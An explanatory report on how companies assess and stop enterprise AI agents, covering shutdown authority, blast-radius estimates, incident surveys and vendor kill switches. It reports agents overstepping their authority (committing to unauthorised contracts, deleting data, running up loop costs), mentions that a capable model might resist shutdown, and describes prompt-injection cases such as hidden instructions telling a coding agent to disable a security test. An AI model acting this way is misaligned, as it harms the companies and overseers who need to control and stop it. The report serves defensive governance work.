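# Operational risk from AI agents in companies, and who has the authority to shut an agent down

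## AI agents at work, the CISO and the decision to stop an agent

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose actions and carry them out through tools, accounts and other systems. Companies use agents to process invoices, fix code, summarise customer cases and draft replies. Agents can also change records, spend money and alter live business systems, so an error can cause a loss before anyone notices it. This is a form of operational risk, which is the risk of loss from failures in processes, people or systems, or from outside events.

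Sometimes the right response is a shutdown, which stops the agent completely. A shutdown may prevent further damage, but it may also interrupt useful work for no good reason. Shutdown authority is the recognised right to order an agent stopped without further permission. Companies have several candidates for this authority, including the chief information security officer (CISO), the executive who leads information security.

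Companies are adopting agents faster than they are making these decisions. The consultancy Deloitte reports that 80% of automation leaders plan to speed up their investment in agents, while only 21% of organisations describe their governance of agents as mature. On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued joint guidance on agents. In its announcement, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) warned of agents gaining more access than intended and of gaps in accountability.

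### How an agent differs from an employee and from ordinary software

*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an agent as a system with at least one generative AI model and "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools and some discretion in using them. Larger systems contain several sub-agents and software to coordinate them. Unlike earlier AI tools, agents can act. The law firm Hunton, summarising the six agencies' guidance in *Cybersecurity Authorities Issue Joint Guidance on the Adoption of Agentic AI Systems*, contrasts agents with tools that produce content or predictions for a person to use. An agent with access to a payment system can send a wrong payment instruction directly, whereas a person would have to send one drafted by a chatbot.

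OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), an August guide for CISOs, compares how an employee, conventional software and an AI agent would each handle an invoice. The employee checks the invoice against the purchase order and the vendor's record, notices anything odd, and either submits it or asks a superior. Conventional software applies fixed rules to every invoice and stops when one falls outside them. An agent reads the invoice and related correspondence, chooses among its available tools, and adapts when information is missing.

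Suppose a company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and invoice processing depends on it. An employee would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and escalate it. Conventional software would stop, because it has no rule for renewals. An agent may treat the renewal as a step towards finishing its task and try to pay. If the vendor is on the approved list and the amount is under the limit, the payment will pass every technical check and commit the company to a contract that nobody authorised.

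OpenAI's remedy is to limit the agent's authority to the task and require independent approval for any new commitment. The approval step has a known weakness. In *Back to the Future*, two NIST identity specialists warn that people who face too many approval requests start to click "allow" by reflex. OpenAI's example is invented, and the company gives no figure for how often agents overstep in this way. But the example shows why deciding to stop an agent can be hard. The payment system's records would show nothing wrong, and only someone who knew what the agent was for would see the problem.

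### Credentials, tokens and the software around the model

A model cannot pay an invoice by itself. In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Oren Perez (2026) explains that a model asked to send an email only emits a request, and sending it depends on the program that holds the email account. OpenAI uses the term "harness" for the layer that connects the model to its instructions, its tools and the computer on which the work happens. Many harnesses reach outside applications through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and the systems they use. An agent's confinement depends on the computer where it runs and the permissions people have set around it, not on the harness alone.

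Those permissions take effect through credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let a program use an account or service. An access token is a digital credential that one system issues and another checks. Biometric Update's *NIST warns token security remains a critical weakness in cloud, federal systems* explains that tokens are used both to authenticate users and software (establish who or what is asking) and to authorise access (determine what the asker may do).

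NIST warns that anyone who holds a "bearer" token or an API key (a string of characters that gives one program access to another) can use it. Neither proves who is presenting it, and developers often leave both unprotected in configuration files and logs. When employees give an agent their own passwords, the company cannot tell from its records what the person did and what the agent did. OpenAI advises companies to give each agent its own identity, with short-lived credentials that cover a single task. Credentials also matter when stopping an agent, because halting it and cancelling its access are separate operations.

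Who can perform those operations depends partly on who runs the agent. In what OpenAI calls an enterprise-managed deployment, the customer controls the machines, the credentials and the access rules, and the provider (the company that supplies the AI model or the platform) only runs the model and processes the data sent to it. In a platform-managed deployment, the provider also operates the harness, and must secure the service and isolate customers from one another. The customer still decides who may use the agent, what data it may reach and when a person must approve an action. A deployment can also mix the two, with a provider's harness working through connectors inside the customer's network.

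Cloud providers and their customers already divide duties in a similar way. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft report for US federal agencies, lists the infrastructure and the issuing of tokens among the provider's usual duties, and access policies and incident response among the customer's. It adds that agencies cannot always see as much as they need to of the services they buy. Similarly, a company whose provider runs its agent can withdraw the access it granted, but it needs the provider's controls to halt the agent itself. OpenAI holds that whoever deployed an agent remains responsible for the outcome, a defensible rule that also suits OpenAI's interests as a seller of agents.

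### The CISO, the other executives and the board

A CISO traditionally protects a company's systems and data by setting security policy, controlling access, watching for intrusions and leading the response to them. With agents, the CISO also oversees software that has its own access, and judges how much harm an agent could still do with controls in place. Not every large company has a CISO. In Deloitte's survey of 662 senior technology leaders at organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 49% of organisations reported having the role in 2026, up from 31% in 2023.

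Other people also have a claim to make these decisions. The chief information officer (CIO) usually runs internal computer systems, and the chief technology officer (CTO) usually directs engineering and the technology in the company's products. Some companies also have a chief data officer. The business owner is the manager accountable for the process an agent performs and its results. Legal staff are responsible for contracts and compliance, and risk staff check that the company stays within the losses it has agreed to accept.

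The subscription renewal would concern nearly all of them. The head of accounts payable, as business owner, wants invoices paid on time, and the CIO's staff maintain the payment system. Lawyers care that software has tried to bind the company to a contract. The CISO needs to know whether the agent made an error or an attacker planted an instruction in an invoice. Each would have a different reason to stop the agent or leave it alone.

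Deloitte advises companies to name a business owner, a technical owner and a risk oversight owner for every significant use of AI, to make one person accountable for the outcome, and to write down who may approve, pause or restrict the system. Under this scheme, the CISO helps define the controls but is not the default owner of the business result. Companies may still be some way from doing this, as only 11% of the technology leaders in the survey counted legal, compliance and risk functions as critical to achieving their objectives.

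The board of directors oversees all these managers, who run the company. Directors typically appoint the chief executive, approve the amount of risk the company will accept, and question the reports that executives bring them. Executives turn the board's limits into budgets, controls and daily decisions. The board's job is to find out beforehand whether somebody can stop an invoice agent at three in the morning and, after a stop, whether it worked, though the board would not normally give the order itself. This job is harder where the limits are vague, and a security chief at a Japanese financial group told Deloitte that many organisations have never clearly defined how much cyber risk they will accept.

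### The four parts of a stop

Laws and policy debates often refer to a "stop button" or a "kill switch" for AI. Perez objects that the phrase makes stopping sound like a purely mechanical matter. He found no stop in roughly four-fifths of the 1,213 incidents of AI harm he analysed, and he argues that a working stop needs institutions as well as a device. His framework breaks a stop into four parts, each with a technical name:

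- *Technical affordances* are what it is possible to interrupt, at what point, how fast, and with what damage from the stop itself.
- *Interruption authority* is who may stop what, under which conditions and against whose objection.
- *Epistemic triggers* are the evidence or signals that justify stepping in.
- *Epistemic standing* is whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or contesting a stop.

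Perez's simplest case is the red button beside an escalator, and he sets it against AI agents at the far end of the scale.

| Part of a stop | Escalator | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| What can be interrupted | The moving steps, at once and in general safely | Parts of a system; halting one may leave others running, and effects already produced elsewhere persist |
| Who may interrupt it | Anyone present, with penalties for misuse | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator each control a part; nobody has authority over the whole |
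| What evidence justifies it | A hazard in plain view | Mostly the firm's own judgement, on evidence the agent may itself corrupt |
| Whose knowledge counts | Any bystander's | Developer, deployer and user each know a part |

Escalators have marked stop buttons, but people can fail to use them in an emergency. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. His clothing caught in the steps and his shirt tightened around his throat. About twelve people walked past, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*, before a passer-by called the emergency number after roughly 18 minutes. Two riders pulled at him briefly and moved on. Nobody pressed the button for more than twenty minutes, until a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey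 died ten days later.

None of those riders needed permission to stop the escalator. In a statement carried in The Nightly's *Escalator accident*, the transit authority reminded the public that anyone can stop an escalator in an emergency with the red button at its top or bottom. It then ran a campaign to repeat the message. Axios' *Another Davis escalator incident* (2026) reported that a bystander hit the emergency stop when the same escalator trapped a woman's clothing on 31 July, and Perez puts the delay at about two minutes. Two accidents cannot prove that the campaign made the difference, but they do show that the right to stop a machine does little good if the people who have it do not think to use it.

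Letting anyone stop an escalator also carries risks. An emergency stop takes effect immediately and can throw riders off their feet, so using it when nothing is wrong can injure people. It may also be impossible to trace who pressed the button. London's railway byelaws impose fines for activating an emergency system without reasonable cause. Washington's transit authority for a time did not publicise its buttons, because officials feared pranksters. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider.

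With agents, all four parts are open to argument. Perez writes about whole legal systems, where developers, deployers and infrastructure firms share control. The problem is narrower inside a single company, which clearly has the right to stop using its own agent. But the company may not have settled who can exercise that right at short notice, and on what evidence. OpenAI wants both the teams that manage agents and the security team to be able to stop one, but does not say who decides when they disagree.

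There are five main answers to the question of who should decide to stop an agent. The first is security staff, who are trained to contain attacks quickly and may not have time to consult others. Some would instead give the decision to the business owner, arguing that security staff may not know how much harm halting a process would do, or whether the agent was doing its job. Others favor an automatic rule because agents act faster than people can confer. A fourth group would let any worker who sees harm stop the agent, as with an escalator's stop button, and accepts that some stops will be mistaken. The fifth answer is a body outside the company, such as a regulator or the model's provider, at least in the gravest cases, because a business that profits from an agent may have little incentive to stop it.

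## How CISOs assess the operational risk of an agent

Before anyone has to stop an agent, the CISO should know how much harm it could do if it kept running. OpenAI's guide gives a short method for estimating this, and *CAGE-1*, by the independent author Roopam Sure (2026), covers much of the same material in more detail. The method estimates the size of a possible loss but not its probability. For the probability, CISOs have to use incident data, which are plentiful but hard to interpret.

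### An inventory with named owners

The assessment starts with a list of the company's agents. OpenAI advises CISOs to include every agent, even pilots, and to record its accountable owner, its business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. Sure also recommends recording the tasks the agent must not perform, and warns that a vague description at this stage undermines all the later steps. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, points out that if an agent has no owner, investigators may be unable to tell whether it is misbehaving or doing what someone configured it to do.

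Many companies cannot list all their agents. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* that employees now build agents inside sales and project-tracking software, and that these often run on the employee's own credentials and get past the usual security controls. The Cloud Security Alliance surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026, according to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*. In the resulting report, *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 82% of respondents had discovered unknown agents in the past year and 68% had high confidence that they could see their agents, so at least half were in both groups. The 82% is partly good news, because a company has to look for unknown agents to find them.

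Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) reports how confident 306 CISOs and other security executives were in their control of agents. Okta, which sells identity-management software, completed the survey in June 2026 and asked how far respondents agreed with statements such as "I know where my agents are". Of the respondents, 47% were confident that they could identify all their agents, 46% that they could control what the agents reach, and 45% that they could authorise individual actions. For each statement, fewer than 30% strongly agreed. Confidence is a poor measure of control, however. German respondents were the most confident, yet 58% of them placed their companies in the two lowest of four maturity levels, though only about 26 Germans took part. A more direct question gave a similar result. In a survey of 202 technology and security leaders by the research firm EMA, 47% lacked a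 reliable inventory of agents, according to *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026).

Clear ownership of agents is even less common. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), only 15% of respondents said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner. DIGIT's *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports on a survey in which fewer than one in ten organisations had formally made someone responsible for their agents' actions.

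Okta found that, among CISOs who were fully confident that they knew where their agents were, about 80% were still highly concerned about excessive access.

### Reach, blast radius and maximum completed effect

OpenAI uses three measures of what an agent could do. An agent's *reachable surface* is the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can send things to. Its *effective blast radius* is the harm it could still cause with enforced controls in place. Its *maximum completed effect* is the most serious outcome it can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

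An agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies has a wide reachable surface, because it reads sensitive records and writes messages meant for outsiders. If a person must approve each message, the agent cannot send a bad one on its own. But it has still read the records, and it may have another permitted way to pass them on. To reduce the blast radius, the CISO has to limit both what the agent can read and what it can send.

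When CISOs assess an agent's operational risk, only enforced controls count. OpenAI calls instructions to the agent a weak defence on their own. It recommends placing each limit as close as possible to the effect it limits, so that the payment system itself, for example, refuses a payment over the threshold. Sure similarly says that logs can prove what an agent did, but not that any limit held. One of its examples lets a finance agent draw up a payment of $75,000 but blocks the agent from sending it until someone with the right authority approves.

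Two outcomes of the same size can differ in how easily a company can undo them. For example, a company can restore an altered record from a backup, but it cannot undo the disclosure of a customer's medical history to an outsider. CISOs also need to ask which effects would be hard to notice, because the damage from an error keeps growing while it goes unnoticed.

Finally, CISOs assess who can influence the agent. An agent takes in emails, documents, web pages and the output of its tools, and any of these may contain text written to manipulate it, an attack known as prompt injection. OpenAI advises tracing the path from each untrusted input to a serious effect and finding the independent barrier between them. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the code contains hidden instructions to install unapproved software and switch off a security test. If the code repository blocks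 both changes and the agent can only propose fixes, the agent may waste time or suggest something harmful, but nothing reaches the live system.

### An invented example: the refund agent

An imaginary online shop lets an agent issue refunds of up to $100 each without approval, at up to 30 a minute. Its maximum exposure is therefore $3,000 a minute, or $180,000 an hour. The $100 limit looks cautious, but nobody makes a decision between one refund and the next, so the maximum completed effect is the whole run of refunds. A daily cap of $50,000 bounds the total. Other controls change the picture in different ways:

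| Controls in force | Most the agent can pay per minute without approval | Most it can pay per day without approval | Time to reach the daily maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 limit, 30 refunds a minute | $3,000 | $4.32 million | 24 hours |
| Same, with a $50,000 daily cap | $3,000 | $50,000 | 16 minutes 40 seconds |
| $50,000 cap, approval above $50 | $1,500 | $50,000 | 33 minutes 20 seconds |
| $50,000 cap, 5 refunds a minute | $500 | $50,000 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
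| Cap lowered to $10,000 | $3,000 | $10,000 | 3 minutes 20 seconds |

Lower speeds and approval thresholds give people time to step in, but this helps only if someone is monitoring the agent. The cap limits the loss even when nobody is monitoring, but once the agent reaches it, customers with valid claims also have to wait. A cap set too low would stop the agent on any busy day.

The CISO also needs to know exactly how the cap works. If it resets at midnight, a fault that begins 17 minutes earlier can cost $100,000 in little more than half an hour. A fault that begins on Friday evening can cost $200,000 by Monday morning, because it can use up four daily caps before staff return. If the shop runs two copies of the agent and each has its own cap, these losses double. The cap does not limit losses if the agent can raise it.

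Other controls change what kind of loss is possible. The shop could set its payment system to allow one refund per order and return money only to the card that paid. An outsider could not then direct refunds to their own account, and the agent could not pay the same customer repeatedly. The shop might still send $50,000 to people who were not owed it, and would have to ask at least 500 customers for the money back. None of these controls protects the customer records that the agent reads to decide on refunds. The CISO has to assess that exposure separately, and it has no natural dollar limit.

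### Failures with and without an attacker

The refund agent could reach its cap in several ways. It might misread the returns policy and treat late parcels as lost ones. It might get no reply from the payment system, assume a refund had failed, and keep reissuing it. A customer might write that a manager had already approved the claim, or hide an instruction in an attached receipt. Someone might steal the agent's access token and send refund requests directly to the payment system.

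The maximum loss may be the same in each case, but different controls are needed. The one-refund-per-order rule stops repeated refunds but does little about the misread policy. If the limit of 30 refunds a minute exists only in the software around the model, a thief with the token can bypass it, and losses can exceed $3,000 a minute. A limit inside the payment system applies to both the thief and the agent.

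Security staff have long experience with attackers and may give less thought to failures that don't involve one. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* argues that the standard lists of threats share this bias, and notes that all seven failure modes added to Microsoft's list in 2026 assume an attacker. The criticism applies less to OpenAI's list, which includes runaway execution, where repeated actions run up costs or spread errors, and combinations of approved tools that produce an effect nobody intended.

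Halamish and Tokarev (2026), two researchers at the data-security company Cyera, collected 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026 for *Agent-Inflicted Damage*. They used an AI model to filter and group the reports, and their team then reviewed the results by hand. They verified 344 cases relevant to companies, and in 188 of these an AI system did direct harm without an outside attacker. The most common damage was deleted data or code (65 cases), followed by disrupted services (30), silent corruption of records or results (23), and financial loss (19). Some of the financial losses, including three separate bills of $47,000, came from agents stuck in loops.

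The catalogue shows that these failures happen and what they look like, but its totals are rough. Another 59 cases involve weak access control or bypassed safeguards and 22 involve exposed data, which brings the sum of the categories to 218. Halamish and Tokarev do not explain how that fits with 188. They also count generously. One of their examples is a leak of customer records from Sears Home Services, which they say involved a publicly accessible database or interface behind a chatbot. That sounds more like a human configuration error than an agent's action. They found only 27 cases between January and November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. Greater public interest in such stories may have contributed. But they also believe, plausibly, that companies keep many leaks and permission errors quiet, which would make the true number higher.

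### When to assess an agent again

An assessment can become outdated because an agent's tools and access can change while the agent stays in use. OpenAI recommends a new review whenever an agent gains tools, data, autonomy or a new place to run. A change by an outside supplier can also require a new review, for example when an update lets a read-only connector write data. OpenAI advises companies to block the new function until its owner has reviewed it.

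Reviewers also have to assess how an agent's tools work in combination. Suppose the shop gives its refund agent a tool for updating customers' card details, so that it can help people whose cards have expired. The tool moves no money itself, but it lets the agent get around the rule that refunds go only to the card on file, because the agent can change the card first. A thief who manipulates the agent could collect up to $50,000 a day, even though the refund limits have not changed.

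Companies seem to handle an agent's retirement worse than any other change to it. Mascellino reports that about 30% of the agent pilots in EMA's survey had stalled or ended, and that many of these kept their credentials and access to live systems. Only 21% of respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance's January survey had a formal process for retiring agents.

### What the incident surveys count

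Surveys published in 2026 give very different estimates of how likely an agent incident is. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) put the share of organisations with an incident at 47% in April. Less than a week later, the Alliance published its January survey, which put it at 65%. The highest figure comes from a survey by the security vendor Trellix, summarised in *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026), and the lowest comes from *The AI agent kill switch problem* (Livingston, 2026).

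| Reported by | Sponsor, respondents and date | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | Zenity; 445 IT and security professionals; September and November 2025 | A security incident involving an agent in the past year | 47% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Token Security; 418 IT and security professionals; January 2026 | At least one agent-related incident in the past year | 65% |
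| Mascellino | Cequence; 202 technology and security leaders; reported September 2026 | An agent acting outside its intended scope | 65% |
| Pogorelec | Trellix; 600 CISOs; reported October 2026 | An insider incident linked to an agent or other autonomous system in the past year | 95% |
| DIGIT | Gravitee; 900 senior technology leaders in the UK and US; reported November 2026 | An agent-related security or privacy incident in the past year | 52% |
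| Livingston | Reported December 2026 | An agent having led to a security incident | 41% |

Most of the spread probably comes from the wording. An agent that "led to" an incident caused it, while "linked to" includes any involvement. Pogorelec points out that the 95% covers every linked incident, serious or not. In the same survey, companies attributed an average of 28% of insider incidents to AI or autonomous systems and the rest to people. Severity also affects the figures. In the EMA survey, 65% had seen an agent act out of scope, but only 29% reported a measurable impact on the organisation. Counting suspected incidents raises the figures too. Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) gives a headline figure of 60% by adding the 24% of organisations that suspected an AI-related incident to the 35% that had confirmed one.

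Companies were adopting agents quickly between the autumn of 2025 and January 2026, which may explain part of the gap between the Alliance's two figures. Timing cannot explain the whole pattern, because the lowest figure is also the latest. The Alliance's January question was also broader and covered more than security incidents. Among respondents who had an incident, 43% reported operational disruption and 35% reported financial loss. The Paypers adds that none reported zero material impact.

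All these surveys count organisations with at least one incident, so a bank with 200 agents and one trivial error counts the same as a shop whose only agent emptied the shop's bank account. As companies add agents, the percentages could rise even if each agent became safer. The surveys also undercount, because respondents can't report incidents they never noticed. Only 16% of respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance's autumn survey were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents, and *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (Pogorelec, 2026) suggests that many organisations could not reconstruct an incident afterwards.

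Nearly every figure also comes from a company that sells a remedy. Zenity, which sells software for securing agents, paid for the autumn survey and helped write the questionnaire, although the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers. Token Security sells tools that discover unknown machine accounts, and its survey's headline finding was that 82% had found unknown agents. Teleport, an identity vendor, blames passwords and other long-lived credentials for giving AI systems too much access. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* reports an incident rate of 67% among organisations that rely heavily on such credentials, against 47% among those that rely on them little. But organisations that are careless with credentials may also be careless in other ways, which could explain some of the difference.

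A sponsor's interest mostly affects which questions a survey includes, how broadly it defines an incident and which result goes in the headline. It doesn't make the numbers false, but it can also affect how the sponsor describes them. Zenity's chief executive said that scope violations were "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". In the survey, 53% of organisations said agents exceeded their permissions occasionally or sometimes, and 8% said they never did. The nine-in-ten figure counts every organisation that did not answer "never" as having routine violations.

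The surveys are good evidence that agent incidents are common and that many companies have agents they do not know about. But a CISO cannot use them to estimate how likely a particular refund agent is to fail this year. The company's own records of blocked actions and near misses, if it keeps them, would be more useful for that.

### Weighing control against usefulness

CISOs know that an agent with no access is safe but useless. *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* (Townsend, 2026) describes security leaders struggling to stop agents with too much access from causing harm. In Okta's survey, however, 48% of organisations put innovation before security. The share was 61% among those only beginning to discover how their staff use AI, so the companies least able to see their agents were the most willing to take the risk. One security leader told Okta, "I love my teams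 using AI", but complained that the tools seem designed to make people share too much with them.

Caution also has drawbacks. According to Mascellino, concerns about security risk were a major factor in 48.5% of the stalled pilots in EMA's survey. Strict controls can also backfire, because employees who find the approved agent too slow may turn to one that the CISO cannot see. When Okta's respondents discover an unapproved tool, 35% typically block it and 29% bring it under control. Okta, which sells a product for bringing such tools under control, warns that blocking alone leads employees to hide their use further.

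In the Cloud Security Alliance's January survey, 53% of companies let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and had people review riskier ones, while 13% let them run fully autonomously. The combined 66% is close to the figure in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), which reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off. It also reports that only 49% of organisations could audit every action an agent took, so some companies let agents act without prior approval and can't check everything they did afterwards.

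Human review can also lead to the reflexive approvals that NIST's specialists warned of. If a third of the refund agent's payments exceed $50 and the shop requires approval for those, the agent running at full speed sends ten requests a minute, leaving a single reviewer six seconds for each. The automatic check for earlier refunds on the same order takes no staff time and doesn't delay honest customers, so it makes sense for a CISO to ask for it first and keep the reviewer for the few claims that look strange.

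## What it takes to stop a running agent

A daily cap limits how much the refund agent can lose, but someone still has to stop the losses. Suppose that one Saturday afternoon the agent starts refunding late parcels as if they were lost, and a customer-service supervisor notices. She can't stop it with a single switch, because the agent consists of a program running on a computer, a model the program calls over a network, a set of credentials, and any work the agent has passed to other software. Stopping each of these takes a separate operation, and different people often have the access to do it.

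### Halting execution and revoking authority

OpenAI tells security teams to treat stopping an agent's execution and revoking its authority as two operations. Ending a task may leave another service holding a valid token. Revocation, which cancels the credentials and permissions through which an agent acts, does not stop work already under way. A complete stop of the refund agent could take six operations, and each one alone would leave something running:

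| Operation | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| End the task | The program that handles the refunds | Valid tokens, queued payments, and any scheduler that starts the task again |
| Disable the agent's identity | New sign-ins and new tokens | The program, using the tokens it already has |
| Revoke issued tokens | Further requests with those tokens | The program, its other credentials, and requests the payment system has already accepted |
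| Cut access to the model | New decisions by the model | Valid tokens, and steps the surrounding software has already begun |
| Isolate the machine or network | Contact between the agent and other systems | Work on other machines, and a thief using a stolen token elsewhere |
| Stop delegated work | Jobs that other agents or services took over | The original agent, which can hand out more |

An agent's tokens can keep working after its identity is disabled. Many tokens carry an expiry time and a digital signature, and the payment system accepts a token after checking those, without contacting the issuer. With an hour left on its token, an agent can spend the shop's full $50,000 cap, and with five minutes left it can spend $15,000. OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials, which reduce this exposure, and also wants every system that accepts them to be notified of revocations. Short-lived tokens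 do not help if the agent can keep renewing them, so someone also has to disable its identity.

Revoking access is more awkward when the agent uses somebody else's credentials. *AI agent governance has an off switch problem* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 214 leaders for the company NewCore. At most of their companies, agents could sign in as the person they worked for. Cancelling those credentials also locks out the employee, and cancelling a shared API key disables every program that uses it.

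Cutting off the model stops the agent from choosing its next step, but work it has already started may continue. If the agent has written and started a script to work through 400 claims, the script can finish without the model. Isolating the machine from the network would cut the script off from the payment system, but it would also disconnect everything else on that machine. If a provider runs the agent, the customer usually has no machine to isolate.

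Delegated work is the hardest part to trace. The refund agent may have asked another agent to email the customers, and it may have queued 200 payments for the evening. Responders can cancel those payments, worth up to $20,000, if they find them in time. OpenAI advises companies to link every action to a task and to the person or system that started it, so that responders know where to look, and to verify that delegated work has stopped. A capable model might resist a shutdown, which is a reason to put these controls in systems that the agent cannot change.

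Some faults don't require all six operations. OpenAI recommends revoking the narrowest authority that will contain the problem. The shop could withdraw the refund tool and leave the agent answering questions about deliveries. But this works only if responders know which capability is at fault. If they suspect a thief or don't know what is happening, a broad stop is safer.

### Okta's three-step procedure

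The "kill switch" in Okta's product for AI agents is a manual procedure, according to an Okta support page. An administrator disables the agent's record in Okta, the application linked to it, and the associated authorization server, which issues access tokens. Once all three are off, the agent cannot obtain new tokens, but existing tokens stay valid until they expire unless an administrator also revokes them.

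The procedure withdraws the agent's authority but leaves its program running and its model available. It may also affect other applications, because any that get their tokens from the same authorization server would stop receiving them.

Only an administrator can carry out the procedure. Policy violations and strange behaviour do not trigger it automatically. Okta tells customers who need a fast response to set up alerts in their security monitoring and to keep a written plan for responding by hand. As of mid-2026, the company planned to add automatic triggers but had not released them.

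How fast this works depends mostly on how long it takes to reach an administrator. Suppose the supervisor spots the first wrong refund, reaches an Okta administrator ten minutes later, and the administrator needs two minutes for the three steps. If the agent's current token then has five minutes left, refunds can continue for 17 minutes, just long enough to reach the $50,000 cap. If the administrator also revokes the token, and the payment system applies the revocation immediately, the loss stops at $36,000. Reaching the administrator took ten minutes in this example, but on a Saturday it could easily take an hour.

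### CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch

CrowdStrike, whose security software runs on its customers' computers, launched its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026. In September, one of its executives had told SiliconANGLE that the company had no kill switch, at least not in the form customers might expect.

CrowdStrike gives differing accounts of what its new AI kill switch can do. In a press release quoted in Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026), the company says a defender can terminate an agent "where it runs", block it from launching again and cut off its access to the company network. On its page of autumn releases, CrowdStrike (2026) says the switch terminates malicious agents in real time and prevents them from running again anywhere in the organisation.

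EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) describes a much narrower control. At launch, it blocked an agent's access to its models through an AI gateway, a checkpoint for traffic between agents and models. The gateway could be CrowdStrike's own or another company's. CrowdStrike planned to add a way to terminate agents on the endpoint, the laptop or server where they run, but gave no date. It was still developing controls for cloud systems, identities, applications and browsers.

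The narrower account is more convincing because CrowdStrike's own material supports it. CrowdStrike (2026) describes control over "AI model access" and a foundation for later containment in the summary of its launch post. Its page of autumn releases carries a notice that it may discuss unreleased features. Subin (2026) likewise reports in *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents* that the switch cuts off the models and leaves the agent's code in place.

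As launched, the switch could stop the refund agent from choosing more refunds if the agent reached its model through a connected gateway. It would not cancel the agent's tokens, recall queued payments, or shut down the model provider, which could go on serving other agents.

According to the press release, an authorised administrator triggers the switch and the software records each action in an audit trail. Subin adds that a person must decide both to cut an agent off and to reinstate it. Daniel Bernard, CrowdStrike's chief business officer, compared the switch to a circuit breaker and called the choice "very binary", so the switch cannot partly restrict an agent. Customers have finer control over the security agents on CrowdStrike's own platform, which analysts can pause or stop mid-task. Those agents are much easier to stop than ones that other companies built and that run across a customer's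 laptops and cloud accounts.

A shop that owned both products could stop its agent from getting new tokens and making new decisions. Its staff would still have to revoke the tokens it already had and find the queued payments themselves.

### What a shutdown cannot undo

Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said companies should see a kill switch as "an emergency brake, not a rewind button". In remarks that Slashdot reproduces, she explains that stopping an agent may prevent further actions without reversing its earlier data access, system changes, messages and transactions.

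Shutting down an agent does not undo the effects it has already had elsewhere. The shop can restore its own order records, but it needs help from the customer or the card company to get money back, and it cannot take back a disclosure. Undoing an action often means taking a new one, such as making a second payment or sending a corrected email, which can also go wrong.

Stopping the refund agent a minute sooner prevents up to 30 refunds. A fast shutdown is valuable when the harm comes from many small actions, but much less so when a single action does most of the damage. An agent that can publish the whole customer database needs an approval or a technical block before it acts, because shutting it down afterwards would only prevent a second publication.

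### Reaching a safe state

Stopping an agent halfway through an action can itself do damage. Suppose the refund agent pays the customer and then marks the order as refunded. If the program halts between the two steps, the customer has the money but the order is not marked as refunded. An employee who takes over the queue may then pay the refund again.

Engineers use the term *safe state* for a condition in which a system can remain without causing harm while people decide what to do next. A stopped escalator is in a safe state. The refund agent is in one when no payment is half finished, the order records match what the payment system did, and new claims are waiting where a person can see them. Ending the program does not guarantee any of these conditions.

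Some agents cannot reach a safe state at once. An agent that is moving customer records to a new database may leave some in the old one and some in the new if it is stopped partway. Its operators should decide before an incident whether to let it finish the current batch or to reverse the batch, since nobody will want to work this out during one. Letting it finish lets it do harm for a little longer, which may be acceptable if the agent is slow or making mistakes, but not if it is copying the records to a thief.

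Developers can make the choice easier by dividing the work into small steps that either complete fully or change nothing, so that a sudden stop leaves at most one step in doubt. A payment system that allows only one refund per order also protects the shop, because it would reject the employee's duplicate refund.

### Preserving the evidence

A hasty shutdown can destroy evidence that investigators need to work out what the agent did and why. The documents and instructions the model was using may exist only in the running program's memory. Switching off the machine usually erases that memory, but isolating the machine and leaving it on preserves it.

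Logs can preserve much of the rest if the company set them up in advance. OpenAI advises recording who or what started each task, which agent acted, the tool and destination it used, the approvals it had and the result. Records from an access gateway can show what the agent tried to do and under what authority. The software around the model may also help explain why the agent did it. OpenAI warns against keeping every prompt and document, because they may contain private data.

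With good records, responders can tell whether an agent completed an action or was blocked. For example, a log entry for a $100 refund is alarming only if the payment system paid the refund.

Revoking an agent's access before halting it often allows a company to limit the damage quickly without losing evidence. If the refund agent keeps paying while investigators spend five minutes copying its memory, the delay could cost $15,000. If someone revokes its payment token first, and it has no other way to pay, the investigators can take their time.

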